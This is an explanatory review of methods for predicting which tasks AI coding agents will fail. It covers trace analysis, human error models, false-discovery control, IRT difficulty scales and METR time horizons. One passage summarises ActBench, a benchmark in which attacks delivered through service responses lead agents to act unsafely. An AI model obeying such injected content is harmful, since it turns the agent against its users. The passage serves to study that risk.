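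One of its patterns would be easier to turn into a forecast. Failed logins, unreachable services and similar obstacles took up 23% of the steps in failed runs and 4% in passed ones. A firm can check before a run whether a job needs a login and whether the agent has one that works. To forecast failure, it would also need the failure rates of jobs with and without working access, because the 23% and 4% are shares of steps, not of runs.

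The differences between failed and successful runs also vary with the type of work. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduced runs to diagrams of states and the moves between them. For the coding agent SWE-agent, successful runs passed through only 9 of 25 states, while failed runs passed through all 25. This contrast is smaller than it looks, because the 16 states found only in failures were rare variants in how the software parsed tool output. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the diagrams for success and failure had the same structure and differed only in how often each move occurred.

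Successful runs can be misleading as well. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study called AgentLens, which found that many successful coding runs rely on fragile trial and error. If the firm counts these as ordinary successes, it will underestimate how often the agent will fail on that kind of ticket.

### When the pattern belongs to the agent

A behaviour that reliably separates failures from successes may not help predict which tasks agents will find hard. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Agents that spent more of their steps on testing generally solved more tasks, though one solved 78% with almost no testing. But each of the six agents studied more closely did about as much testing on small fixes as on large ones. The stronger agents spent 35% to 37% of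 their steps on testing, and the weaker ones 12% to 19%. The amount of testing could therefore help a firm choose an agent, but not decide which tickets to give it.

Run length can also be a misleading sign of failure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that failed runs were longer for all 19 of their agents. But when they compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Length looks like a fault in the overall figures because hard tasks produce both long runs and many failures. If the firm listed "took too many steps" as a failure pattern and cut long runs short, it might stop some runs that would have succeeded.

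The conversion also fails at step 3 for one pattern in their study. Twelve tasks needed no more than ten changes in a single file, and human annotators had judged that each would take less than an hour, yet none of the 19 agents solved any of them. The best agent found the right file every time, but in ten of the twelve cases it misjudged where or how broadly to intervene, often by treating a symptom rather than its cause.

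One of these tasks concerned Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some screens the library doubles a chart's resolution for display, and a bug caused it to save the doubled value. Each time someone saved and reopened a chart, the resolution doubled again. The correct fix changed three lines so that the library saved the original value. The agent instead tried to stop the doubling by editing four files that control the display.

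A plausible condition for this pattern is that the cause lies in a different part of the program from the symptom. An engineer can't tell this from the ticket, because finding the cause is part of the task. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the twelve unsolved tasks with 25 similarly small ones that every agent had solved, using 90 features. Five features differed noticeably, about as many as chance would produce. Four of them described the grading tests, which the firm wouldn't have. The fifth was whether the report included code that reproduced the bug. Two-thirds of the unsolved tasks included it, compared with a quarter of the solved ones.

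Those shares correspond to 8 of the 12 unsolved tasks and 6 of the 25 solved ones, so 8 of the 14 reports with such code, or 57%, were solved by no agent. That figure is not a reliable failure rate, because the comparison leaves out all the tasks that only some agents solved, and the rate among ordinary reports could be quite different. Anthropic's warning about tasks that nobody ever solves also applies, since some of the 12 may have faulty tests.

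### A precedent from the study of human error

Safety engineers have long needed to estimate how often people will make mistakes in nuclear plants, on railways and in hospitals. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, estimates this from the task and its conditions. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) describes how an assessor assigns the task to one of nine general types, each with a nominal error probability, and then chooses from a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum effect, the largest factor by which it should raise the error rate. Unfamiliarity with the task has a maximum effect of about 17, time pressure about 11 and boredom about 1.4.

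Conditions are rarely present in full, so the assessor also estimates a proportion between 0 and 1 for each. The error probability is then

$$P = P_0 \prod_i \left[(E_i - 1)A_i + 1\right],$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal probability, $E_i$ the maximum effect of condition $i$ and $A_i$ its assessed proportion.

For example, a task might have a nominal error probability of 0.003. The operator is somewhat unfamiliar with the task, which the assessor rates at 0.2, and somewhat short of time, which the assessor rates at 0.3. Unfamiliarity contributes a factor of (17 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 4.2, and time pressure contributes (11 − 1) × 0.3 + 1 = 4. The estimated error probability is 0.003 × 4.2 × 4, or about 0.05.

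A second assessor who put unfamiliarity at 0.4 would get nearly 0.09. Guo and Sun (2020), in *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach*, criticise HEART because this proportion depends so heavily on one expert's judgement. Bell and Williams treat the proportion as how much of the condition applies, but Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, describe it as essentially the likelihood that the condition exists.

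HEART's multipliers avoid the problem of missing successes because they come from studies that measured error rates under different conditions. Few such studies exist. When Bell and Williams updated the method, they searched some 25,000 papers and other sources for experiments that had usable error data and at least ten participants per condition, all representative of the working population. Only 180 papers qualified.

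Bell and Williams kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because they had found no new evidence either way. They revised the other six. For example, they raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. They are confident about which conditions matter and which matter more, but less confident about the size of the effects.

Bell and Williams report that several validation studies found HEART's estimates broadly correlate with known error rates. They don't say how far the estimates were from the true values, and Williams is assessing his own method. A correlation is also stronger evidence that HEART ranks tasks correctly than that its probabilities are accurate.

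### Do the factors multiply?

HEART multiplies its factors, which assumes that each has the same proportional effect regardless of the others. In a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Baweja and colleagues looked for a justification for this. They interviewed eight specialists, mostly developers of methods for estimating human error, who generally described multiplication as a historical convention. All but one thought that the factors influence one another. The experiments in the review, on combinations such as heat and noise, gave mixed results but generally supported adding the effects.

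The choice between adding and multiplying matters even with two factors. In the HEART example, unfamiliarity adds 3.2 times the nominal probability and time pressure adds 3 times. Adding these to the nominal probability gives 0.003 × 7.2, or about 0.02, less than half the estimate from multiplying. Multiplying can also give an impossible probability, such as 3.74 when the nominal probability is 0.02 and both conditions are fully present.

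AI agents fail far more often than trained operators, so the firm would run into this problem quickly. Suppose its engineers add a second feature, whether the ticket involves code that many other parts of the program use, and so divide the same 1,000 runs into four groups.

| Ticket | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 600 | 108 | 18% |
| Shared code only | 150 | 67 | 45% |
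| Late constraint only | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Both features | 50 | 35 | 70% |

Each feature alone multiplies the 18% failure rate by 2.5. Multiplying by 2.5 twice gives a predicted failure rate of 112% for tickets with both features. Adding 27 percentage points to 18% for each feature gives 72%. Multiplying the odds of failure by about 3.7 for each feature gives 75%. Adding works well in this invented case, but with more features it could also exceed 100%, which multiplying the odds never can.

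The firm would also count some risk twice if it treated overlapping features as separate factors. For example, nearly every ticket with a late constraint might also be long. Other features may add risk only in combination. Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* used a statistical method called factor analysis to look for such combinations in human error.

With two features, the engineers don't need these formulas, because they can count the 35 failures in 50 runs directly. Ten yes-or-no features would create 1,024 possible groups, which is more than the runs they have labelled.

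## Testing whether a failure pattern is real

The firm's engineers began with one error and looked for the kind of ticket that triggers it. They could also record everything they can about each ticket, from its length to its filing date, and see which features correlate with failure. If they try enough features, some will seem to predict failure by chance.

### Patterns that arise by chance

Suppose the engineers test 100 features on their 1,000 labelled runs, and none of the features is related to failure. For each feature, they compare the failure rates with and without it, as before. They use the common 5% significance level, which counts a gap as significant if chance would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. Each feature therefore has about a 5% chance of appearing significant, and the engineers should expect about five false patterns. If the features are independent,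 the probability of at least one false pattern is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

These false patterns can look convincing. If each feature appears in a quarter of the runs and 30% of runs fail, the largest of the 100 gaps will typically be about 9 percentage points. With only 100 labelled runs, the largest gap will typically be about 27 points, as large as the one the engineers found for late constraints. The engineers might also run extra tests without noticing, such as by moving the cutoff for a "long" ticket until the gap looks impressive.

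To guard against false patterns, the engineers can write down the feature, the direction of the gap and the smallest gap they would care about, then test the pattern on tasks that played no part in the search, such as those in the firm's other 1,000 logs. If they tested five false patterns this way, each would have about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gap in the same direction again, so the chance that at least one would pass the test is roughly one in eight. All runs of one ticket should stay on the same side of the split between search and test logs, because otherwise the test would include tickets whose results had already helped to suggest the pattern.

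The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a statistical correction, can also make the original search stricter. It uses each feature's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The procedure sorts the p-values of $L$ features from smallest to largest, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th p-value is at most $qr/L$, and accepts the first $r$ features. With 100 features and $q = 0.10$, a feature passing alone would need a p-value of at most 0.001, but five could pass together if the largest of their p-values was at most 0.005. Under suitable conditions, false patterns will make up no more than 10% of the findings on average.

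### JANUS and its decoys

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose JANUS, a procedure that screens candidate failure patterns and then checks them on fresh examples. They tested it on question answering with one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Most research on testing failure patterns also concerns question answering, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether the input is long. It divides the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set, and calculates the gap in error rates between discovery questions with and without each property. It creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy has as many yeses as the real property but no systematic connection with the model's errors, so its gap is an example of what chance can produce.

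The next step is to find a threshold that many real properties clear and few decoys do. If $R$ of the $L$ real properties and $D$ of the $K$ decoys have gaps of at least $\tau$, the estimated share of false patterns is

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau) = \frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}.$$

For example, suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 10 of 200 decoys clear a threshold. Since 5% of the decoys clear it, about 0.5 of the 10 real properties would be expected to clear it by chance, so the estimated share of chance results among the 6 is 0.5/6, or 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. It confirms a property only if the gap on the holdout set is at least 10 percentage points and in the same direction.

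Repantis and colleagues first used JANUS on 160 questions in which they had planted a difficulty. For each question, the model had to find a project's renewal code in a set of linked tables. In half of the questions, it could get from the project to the code in one step. In the other half, it had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The model got 65% of the three-step questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the one-step questions. In one error, it gave the vendor's identifier as the answer, as if it had stopped after the first step.

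Five of the six patterns JANUS confirmed were the long chain, alone or combined with something else, so they amount to one finding. In the sixth, the model made fewer errors when the rows it needed were near the ends of the tables (22.5% compared with 50%). The researchers treat this pattern as specific to this experiment.

JANUS confirmed no failure patterns in samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. SliceLine, a search tool, found suspicious groups in the same results, including one in LongBench v2 with a 93% error rate. A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows how such findings can fail to hold up under further testing. Of 34 properties, 20 had gaps of at least 10 points on the discovery questions, but only one had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys. That gap fell from 36 points on the discovery questions to 5 on the holdout questions.

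The decoys did no better than the standard correction, Benjamini–Hochberg with $q = 0.10$, which selected the same six patterns in the planted test and none on the public benchmarks. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern could exist, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of simulations, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg followed by the same holdout check. More decoys reduced the false reports, but the firm has little reason to prefer JANUS to Benjamini–Hochberg.

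The small samples and strict rules make real patterns easy to miss. In simulations with one true pattern, JANUS confirmed a difference of 5 to 15 percentage points only 0.4% to 9.7% of the time. To confirm a pattern in about 80% of simulations, it needed a true difference of 36 to 47 points, depending on the benchmark's sample size and number of properties. The lack of confirmed patterns on the public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the model's errors there have no pattern.

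The firm can estimate how many fresh runs it needs. Let $p_0$ be the failure rate without the feature, $\delta$ the true gap, $c$ the smallest gap that counts as confirmation and $\pi$ the share of runs with the feature. For a probability of passing the holdout check whose normal quantile is $z$ (0.84 for 80%), Repantis and colleagues give the approximation

$$n \gtrsim \frac{z^2}{(\delta - c)^2}\left[\frac{(p_0+\delta)(1-p_0-\delta)}{\pi} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right].$$

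Suppose a quarter of tickets have a feature, 23% of the others fail, and the engineers require a gap in failure rates of at least 10 points. Showing such a gap would take only a few dozen fresh runs if the true gap is 27 points, about 330 if it is 15, and about 2,000 if it is 12, which is twice as many as the firm has left. The formula assumes that runs are independent, so repeated runs of the same ticket count for less than runs of different tickets.

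### Finding patterns and teaching them to people

A real pattern helps the firm only if it covers enough failures to matter and an engineer can recognise it in a new ticket. Mozannar and colleagues taught people a language model's failure patterns and found that this did not make them more accurate when answering questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) later investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

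They first checked whether patterns of a useful size exist. They grouped questions by the datasets' own labels, such as the school subject or the mathematical skill involved, and calculated two figures for each group. Coverage is the group's share of all the model's errors, the kind of figure a catalogue reports. The error ratio is the group's wrong answers divided by its right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if this ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least a third of the questions wrong.

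On MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. The researchers excluded one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the results. On the mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, every subject qualified for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the result can't help anyone choose between subjects.

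Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automated methods could rediscover the groups that had qualified, which they treated as known patterns. One method gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. Another, IntegrAI, which Mozannar and colleagues had used, clustered similar questions and had a language model describe each cluster. A language model scored the best match for each known pattern from 1 to 5, where 4 is a strong match and 3 often leaves out something important. Prompting GPT-4o with the questions alone produced average scores between 2.9 and 4.5 across seven combinations of model and dataset, while IntegrAI never exceeded 3.25. Clustering may not be the reason for IntegrAI's lower scores, because another clustering method scored 4.5 on the MMLU mathematics questions, though only 1.7 on the health questions.

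These scores measure how many known patterns a method recovers, not how many false ones it adds, so a method could score well by producing a long list that happened to include the right descriptions. The firm could use a language model to suggest patterns from its logs, but it would still have to test each one on new tasks.

Finally, 20 people said whether they would use the model for each of 20 MMLU questions. They then learned descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's errors, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d). This contrasts with the earlier result because people can correctly decide not to trust a model without knowing the answer themselves.

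The study had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without the lesson, so familiarity may explain some of the gain. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Even so, their accuracy fell on four subjects, including from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think the participants applied the descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. The firm's engineers could make the same mistake with a true but loosely worded pattern.

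### Writing new tasks that fit a pattern

A more demanding test is to write new tasks that fit the pattern and see whether the model fails them. This can reveal that a description fits the old failures but leaves out what made those tasks difficult.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, tested failure patterns with a method called Self-Challenge. They collected 189 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and asked GPT-4 to summarise the errors, which gave 14 patterns. GPT-4 then wrote and answered 40 new questions for each pattern, ten in each of four subject areas, and people checked the answers. The researchers used this feedback to refine the pattern descriptions over two rounds, and dropped patterns if GPT-4 consistently answered more than half of the questions correctly. For the eight patterns that remained, GPT-4 wrote 2,400 more questions on 30 new topics,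 and the researchers kept the 1,835 that had answers they could check.

GPT-4 failed 55% of the final questions, but the rate varied greatly between patterns.

| Pattern | GPT-4's failure rate on new questions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating text | 91% |
| Complex counting or identification | 78% |
| Confusion about times and events | 62% |
| Recursive and unusual patterns | 58% |
| Complex sentence structure | 43% |
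| Bias towards well-known information | 34% |
| Assuming that something exists | 32% |
| Complex logic and paradoxes | 32% |

The last four patterns had survived a rule meant to remove those that GPT-4 could mostly handle, yet it answered most of the new questions on them correctly. Part of the drop in its failure rate may come from the new topics and the filtering. Some drop is also expected because the patterns were selected on only 40 questions each, and GPT-4 will have done unusually badly on some of those sets by chance.

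The patterns at the top of the table have a plausible mechanism. For example, one question asked how many words in a sentence had "e" as their third letter and ended in "n". Language models don't receive the spelling directly, because a token often contains several letters. Forecasters also need patterns like this one, because they can recognise a request to count or rearrange letters before giving it to the model.

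*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for failures. The system starts from questions that a model has already failed. At each step it either writes a question on a new topic or varies an existing one, for example by swapping the people or places in it. It favours questions whose earlier variants often led to failures, and questions it has rarely explored. It can search the web and run Python code to work out the correct answers.

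Across 12 models and five starting benchmarks, the models failed between 31% and 90% of ProbeLLM's questions. These rates overstate how often the models would fail ordinary questions, because the system is designed to find failures. The firm would get a similarly inflated estimate if it wrote variants of the worst tickets in the backlog. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct, but a search for failures may turn up a disproportionate share of the faulty ones, since a model that answers those questions correctly will seem to have failed.

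ProbeLLM groups the failures into patterns only after the search. For the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this figure, between 32% and 51% of cases belonged to no group. A language model then describes each group from a few typical failures and some less typical ones, which ProbeLLM pairs with the most similar questions the tested model got right. People rated the descriptions as faithful and useful, but the failures used to write a description can't also confirm it. Confirming it would take new questions, written from the description alone and counted whether or not the tested model fails them.

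### Whether the feature causes the failure

Even a high failure rate on new questions doesn't show that the pattern caused the failures. Chen and colleagues had no matching questions without each pattern for comparison, so GPT-4 might have failed some questions because they were obscure or long. ProbeLLM's pairs come closer to showing cause, but two questions can be similar overall and still differ in several ways that affect whether a model fails.

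A paired test would settle the question by using two versions of a task that differ only in the feature. The firm's engineers could take 40 tickets with a late constraint and write a second version of each, moving the constraint next to the step where the agent needs it. The wording, code and grading tests would stay the same. The agent would attempt each version from a fresh copy of the code.

As an invented example, suppose the agent fails both versions of 11 tickets, completes both versions of 19, fails only the late version of nine, and fails only the early version of one. Its failure rate is then 50% when the constraint comes late and 30% when it comes early. If the constraint's position made no difference, each of the ten tickets with differing results would be equally likely to fail in either version, and a split of nine to one or wider would happen about 2% of the time. This comparison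 allows for the agent's inconsistency between runs, although repeating each version several times would give a more precise estimate.

The firm can sort its backlog without this test, but it needs the test before asking everyone to rewrite their tickets. Moving the constraints will help only if their position causes the failures.

### Evidence from agents

A pattern in agent failures can reflect how researchers built the benchmark. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined ActBench, which tests whether attacks can lead agents to act unsafely. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they analysed, the harmful content had reached the agent through a response from a service. But 84.6% of the tasks they labelled delivered the attack that way, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that service responses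 are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the types of behaviour and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 means no difference, and its interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data couldn't show whether the route mattered.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also report a matched comparison from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. The agents succeeded on 58.9% of bugs when they started each one with a correct version of the code, but on only 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier work. This is good evidence that inherited code causes failures. The firm can use this in a forecast because it knows in advance whether a ticket builds on unchecked changes by the agent.

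Testing the cause of an error is harder in the middle of a run. To find the steps that caused a failure, *CausalFlow* (2026) changes steps and tests whether the result improves. It covers mathematics, programming and web research, but it tests steps within a run, and a forecast needs features of the task. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied web agents that try to use page elements that don't exist. Removing the agent's chosen valid action led to this error in only 38% of cases, and the new run diverged from the original within one step, after which the two runs differed in more than the removed action.

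Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose freezing a run partway through, changing only the history that the agent sees, and letting it continue. They found that a saved state that seems complete may not reproduce the original run. In a test environment where tools failed at random, they saved 24 states and continued each one using a fixed set of rules in place of a model. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the copies left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched.

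A paired test of tickets avoids this problem because both versions start from the beginning. The runs can diverge as soon as the agent reads the ticket, since the engineers are only comparing how often each version fails.

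## Task difficulty as a single number, and how well it can be predicted

The firm's engineers have found one feature of tickets that is associated with failure, and they could find others. To rank 200 tickets, though, they need to combine the features into one estimate per ticket. Exam designers handle a similar problem by giving every question a difficulty and every student an ability on the same scale. Several research groups now do this with tasks and AI agents.

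### Ability minus difficulty

The method is item response theory, or IRT. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, agent $a$ has an ability $\theta_a$, task $t$ has a difficulty $\beta_t$, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_a - \beta_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \beta_t)}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance of success. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.7.

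Ge and colleagues fitted this formula to public results from four coding benchmarks, treating an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold. The fit gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a value of 2.01 and the scaffold mini-SWE-agent a value of −0.46, so the pair's ability is 1.55. The table shows the formula applied to a task of average difficulty from each of three of the benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, and in GSO agents have to make programs run nearly as fast as an expert's version.

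| Average task in | Difficulty | Ability minus difficulty | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −0.87 | 2.42 | 92% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.41 | 1.14 | 76% |
| GSO | 2.91 | −1.36 | 20% |

If the same model used the scaffold OpenHands CodeAct 2.1, which has an ability of 0.55, its predicted success on the SWE-bench Pro task would rise from 76% to 90%. All these predictions are somewhat too high because the average difficulties leave out tasks that no agent solved. Many of the scaffold ability estimates are also uncertain, since 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data.

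A computer estimates agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties by searching for the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Unlike a plain failure rate, these estimates account for which agents attempted each task. If strong agents fail one task half the time and weak agents fail a second task half the time, the first task is harder even though the failure rates are equal.

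The firm can't make that adjustment from its own logs, because it has used only one agent. If the agent fails 30% of the time on some kind of ticket, its ability exceeds the difficulty by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, which is the same information as the failure rate, on a log-odds scale. To separate ability from difficulty, the firm would need results from several agents on overlapping tasks.

The Rasch model also assumes that all agents find the same tasks hard. If one agent is more likely to fail a migration than a bug fix, every agent must be. A model with several difficulty scales would not require this. Ge and colleagues tested how well a single scale predicts results by hiding some results at random, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. The model reached an AUROC of 0.939 on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.810 on GSO. One number per task may be too few for GSO, or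 GSO may have too few results to estimate that number well.

### What else the number contains

A fitted difficulty summarises which agents failed a task, whatever the reason. Krsteski and Meyer therefore call it apparent difficulty, since it can also reflect whether the task is feasible, how strict the grader is and how familiar the task is to the models. An impossible task goes to the top of the scale, and so does an easy one whose tests require a function name that the ticket never mentions. If the fix was in a model's training data, the task will look easy even if it would otherwise need a lot of reasoning.

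Krsteski and Meyer cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found material problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. They are among the tasks models fail most often, so a predictor that learns difficulty from this benchmark will partly learn what makes a task unfair.

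If an agent failed one of the firm's own tickets because the test server was misconfigured, the engineers should remove that ticket before making any estimates. Otherwise, the forecast will overestimate how hard similar tickets are.

### Human time as a rival scale

AI agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. This is clear without a catalogue of past failures, so a forecast from task length alone is the baseline that any more elaborate forecast has to beat.

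Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the pattern on a measured scale. Their organisation, METR, evaluates what AI systems can do. They timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, ranging from choices that take a second to projects that take 30 hours, and estimated the times for the rest. Twelve leading models and a few others attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. For a task that takes people time $t$, they model an agent's chance of success as

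$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(s\,(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $h$ is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and $s$ is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. This is IRT with the difficulty read off a stopwatch. The logarithm of human time takes the place of $\beta$, and the logarithm of the horizon takes the place of $\theta$.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. For the models in the study, the task length at which success reaches 80% was four to six times shorter than the horizon. If o3's was five times shorter, the formula gives it an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task, 50% at 110 minutes, 34% at four hours and 19% at ten hours. Newer models have much longer horizons, but the calculation is the same.

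Kwa and colleagues regressed success rates, averaged across models, on the logarithm of the time humans take to do a task. They got an $R^2$ of about 0.8, meaning that time accounted for about 80% of the variation. A firm can also estimate this time before it runs any agents.

The firm has to decide whose time to use as the measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of issues from one of their own code repositories to its maintainers and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor needed 81. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The sample is tiny, but the result is plausible because an agent, like a contractor, starts without years of knowledge of the code. If the firm's engineers rate each ticket by how long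 it would take them, they will probably underestimate how hard it is for the agent.

Long tasks are also harder to time. The recorded times for the longest tasks are probably too short, because the researchers counted only successful attempts and people often failed those tasks.

Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the example of simple spatial reasoning, which people do quickly but AI systems may be unable to do. It also notes that some tasks would take a person an extremely long time but an AI system very little.

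In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed a later METR collection of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to find where human time stops being informative about difficulty. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log time. The curve rises fairly steadily, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for these systems than one that takes 3. The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Many of the firm's bug fixes may fall in the flat stretch, where sorting by length would do little to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

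Nguyen and Fithian also report that in 83% of the pairings of a system with a task, repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60% if success depended only on length, through the straight-line model, and each run were an independent draw. So among tasks of the same length, a given system nearly always solves many and nearly always fails many others. Length can't distinguish these two groups, but some other feature of the task might.

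Human time may be a much weaker baseline in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it correlated little with success on questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found it a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### From one scale to the other

If human time and fitted difficulty measure nearly the same thing, researchers can convert one into the other. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested this by fitting difficulties to model results from several benchmarks at once. They used a version of IRT with a second number for each task, its discrimination $a_t$:

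$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a_t(\theta - \beta_t)\big).$$

When $a_t$ is large, the chance of success rises sharply once an agent is able enough. When $a_t$ is zero, every agent has the same chance of success, so the task gives no information about ability.

For METR's tasks, which come with human completion times, difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of time, with an $R^2$ of 0.81. Each unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task that takes ten times as long is about 2.8 units harder. The order of difficulty changed little when Liu and colleagues removed half the recorded results at random and refitted the model, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the new order and the old one.

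Liu and colleagues then used the line to estimate human times for benchmarks outside METR's collection. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time that the first human solver needed. But the $R^2$ was only 0.45, and they had left out challenges that no model solved because they considered the difficulty estimates for those unreliable.

The straight line and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found are compatible, because METR's tasks run from seconds to many hours, and a line can fit well over such a range while missing a local bend. Krsteski and Meyer found a looser connection between difficulty and human time on a more varied set of tasks. Their calibration of fitted difficulty to time gave a rank correlation of only 0.42 for 1,676 tasks with human times.

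BRIDGE infers human time from the results of models that have already attempted the task, whereas the firm needs to predict those results in advance. But Liu and colleagues also asked language models how long a task would take an expert, which the firm could do beforehand. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 bunched together and separated the longer tasks poorly. On Cybench, the models got the order roughly right but consistently overestimated the times. A model's estimate might therefore help to rank some kinds of task, but the firm shouldn't put it straight into METR's formula.

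### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

Ge and colleagues predict the difficulty of tasks that no agent has attempted. They first fit difficulties to past results, then learn a formula that predicts a task's difficulty from its features. They use two kinds of features. The first is an embedding, a long list of numbers taken from inside a language model after it has read the task and its reference solution. The second is a set of 15 ratings, most of them by Claude Opus 4.6. The ratings include how specific the error report is, how hard the cause will be to find, how hard a fix will be to check, and how much of the code an engineer may need to understand. For three of the ratings, a second model explored the code.

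The formula multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_j \left(\beta_j - w^\top f_j - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $f_j$ is the list of features for task $j$. The first part penalises wrong difficulties and the second penalises large weights. Without that second penalty, a formula with thousands of embedding values could match the old tasks perfectly by exploiting coincidences, and then fail on new ones.

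The table gives the AUROC on new tasks from each benchmark. The baseline uses only each agent's average success rate. The next column uses ratings based only on the task's text. The "all sources" column combines embeddings with ratings made by a model that had also seen the tests and the reference solution.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Text only | All sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
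| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

On SWE-bench Verified, predicting from the task's text alone closes about 30% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, and using all the sources together closes about 54%. On GSO, the text alone is no better than the baseline, and adding the state of the code raises the score only to 0.713. It seems hard to tell from a request to make a function faster how difficult the work will be.

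The ceilings are somewhat too high because each comes from an IRT model fitted to every result, including the ones it then predicts. The effect is small on SWE-bench Verified but large on GSO, where the AUROC was far lower when the model predicted results left out of the fitting.

Without reference solutions, the firm can't expect an AUROC of 0.841, but it might have tests if its engineers write them before handing over a ticket. On SWE-bench Verified, adding tests to the text and code raised the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.833, close to the 0.841 reached with solutions. Some of that gain could come from recognising unfair tests, which OpenAI's audit found in the benchmark, and the firm wouldn't get that part if its own tests were sound.

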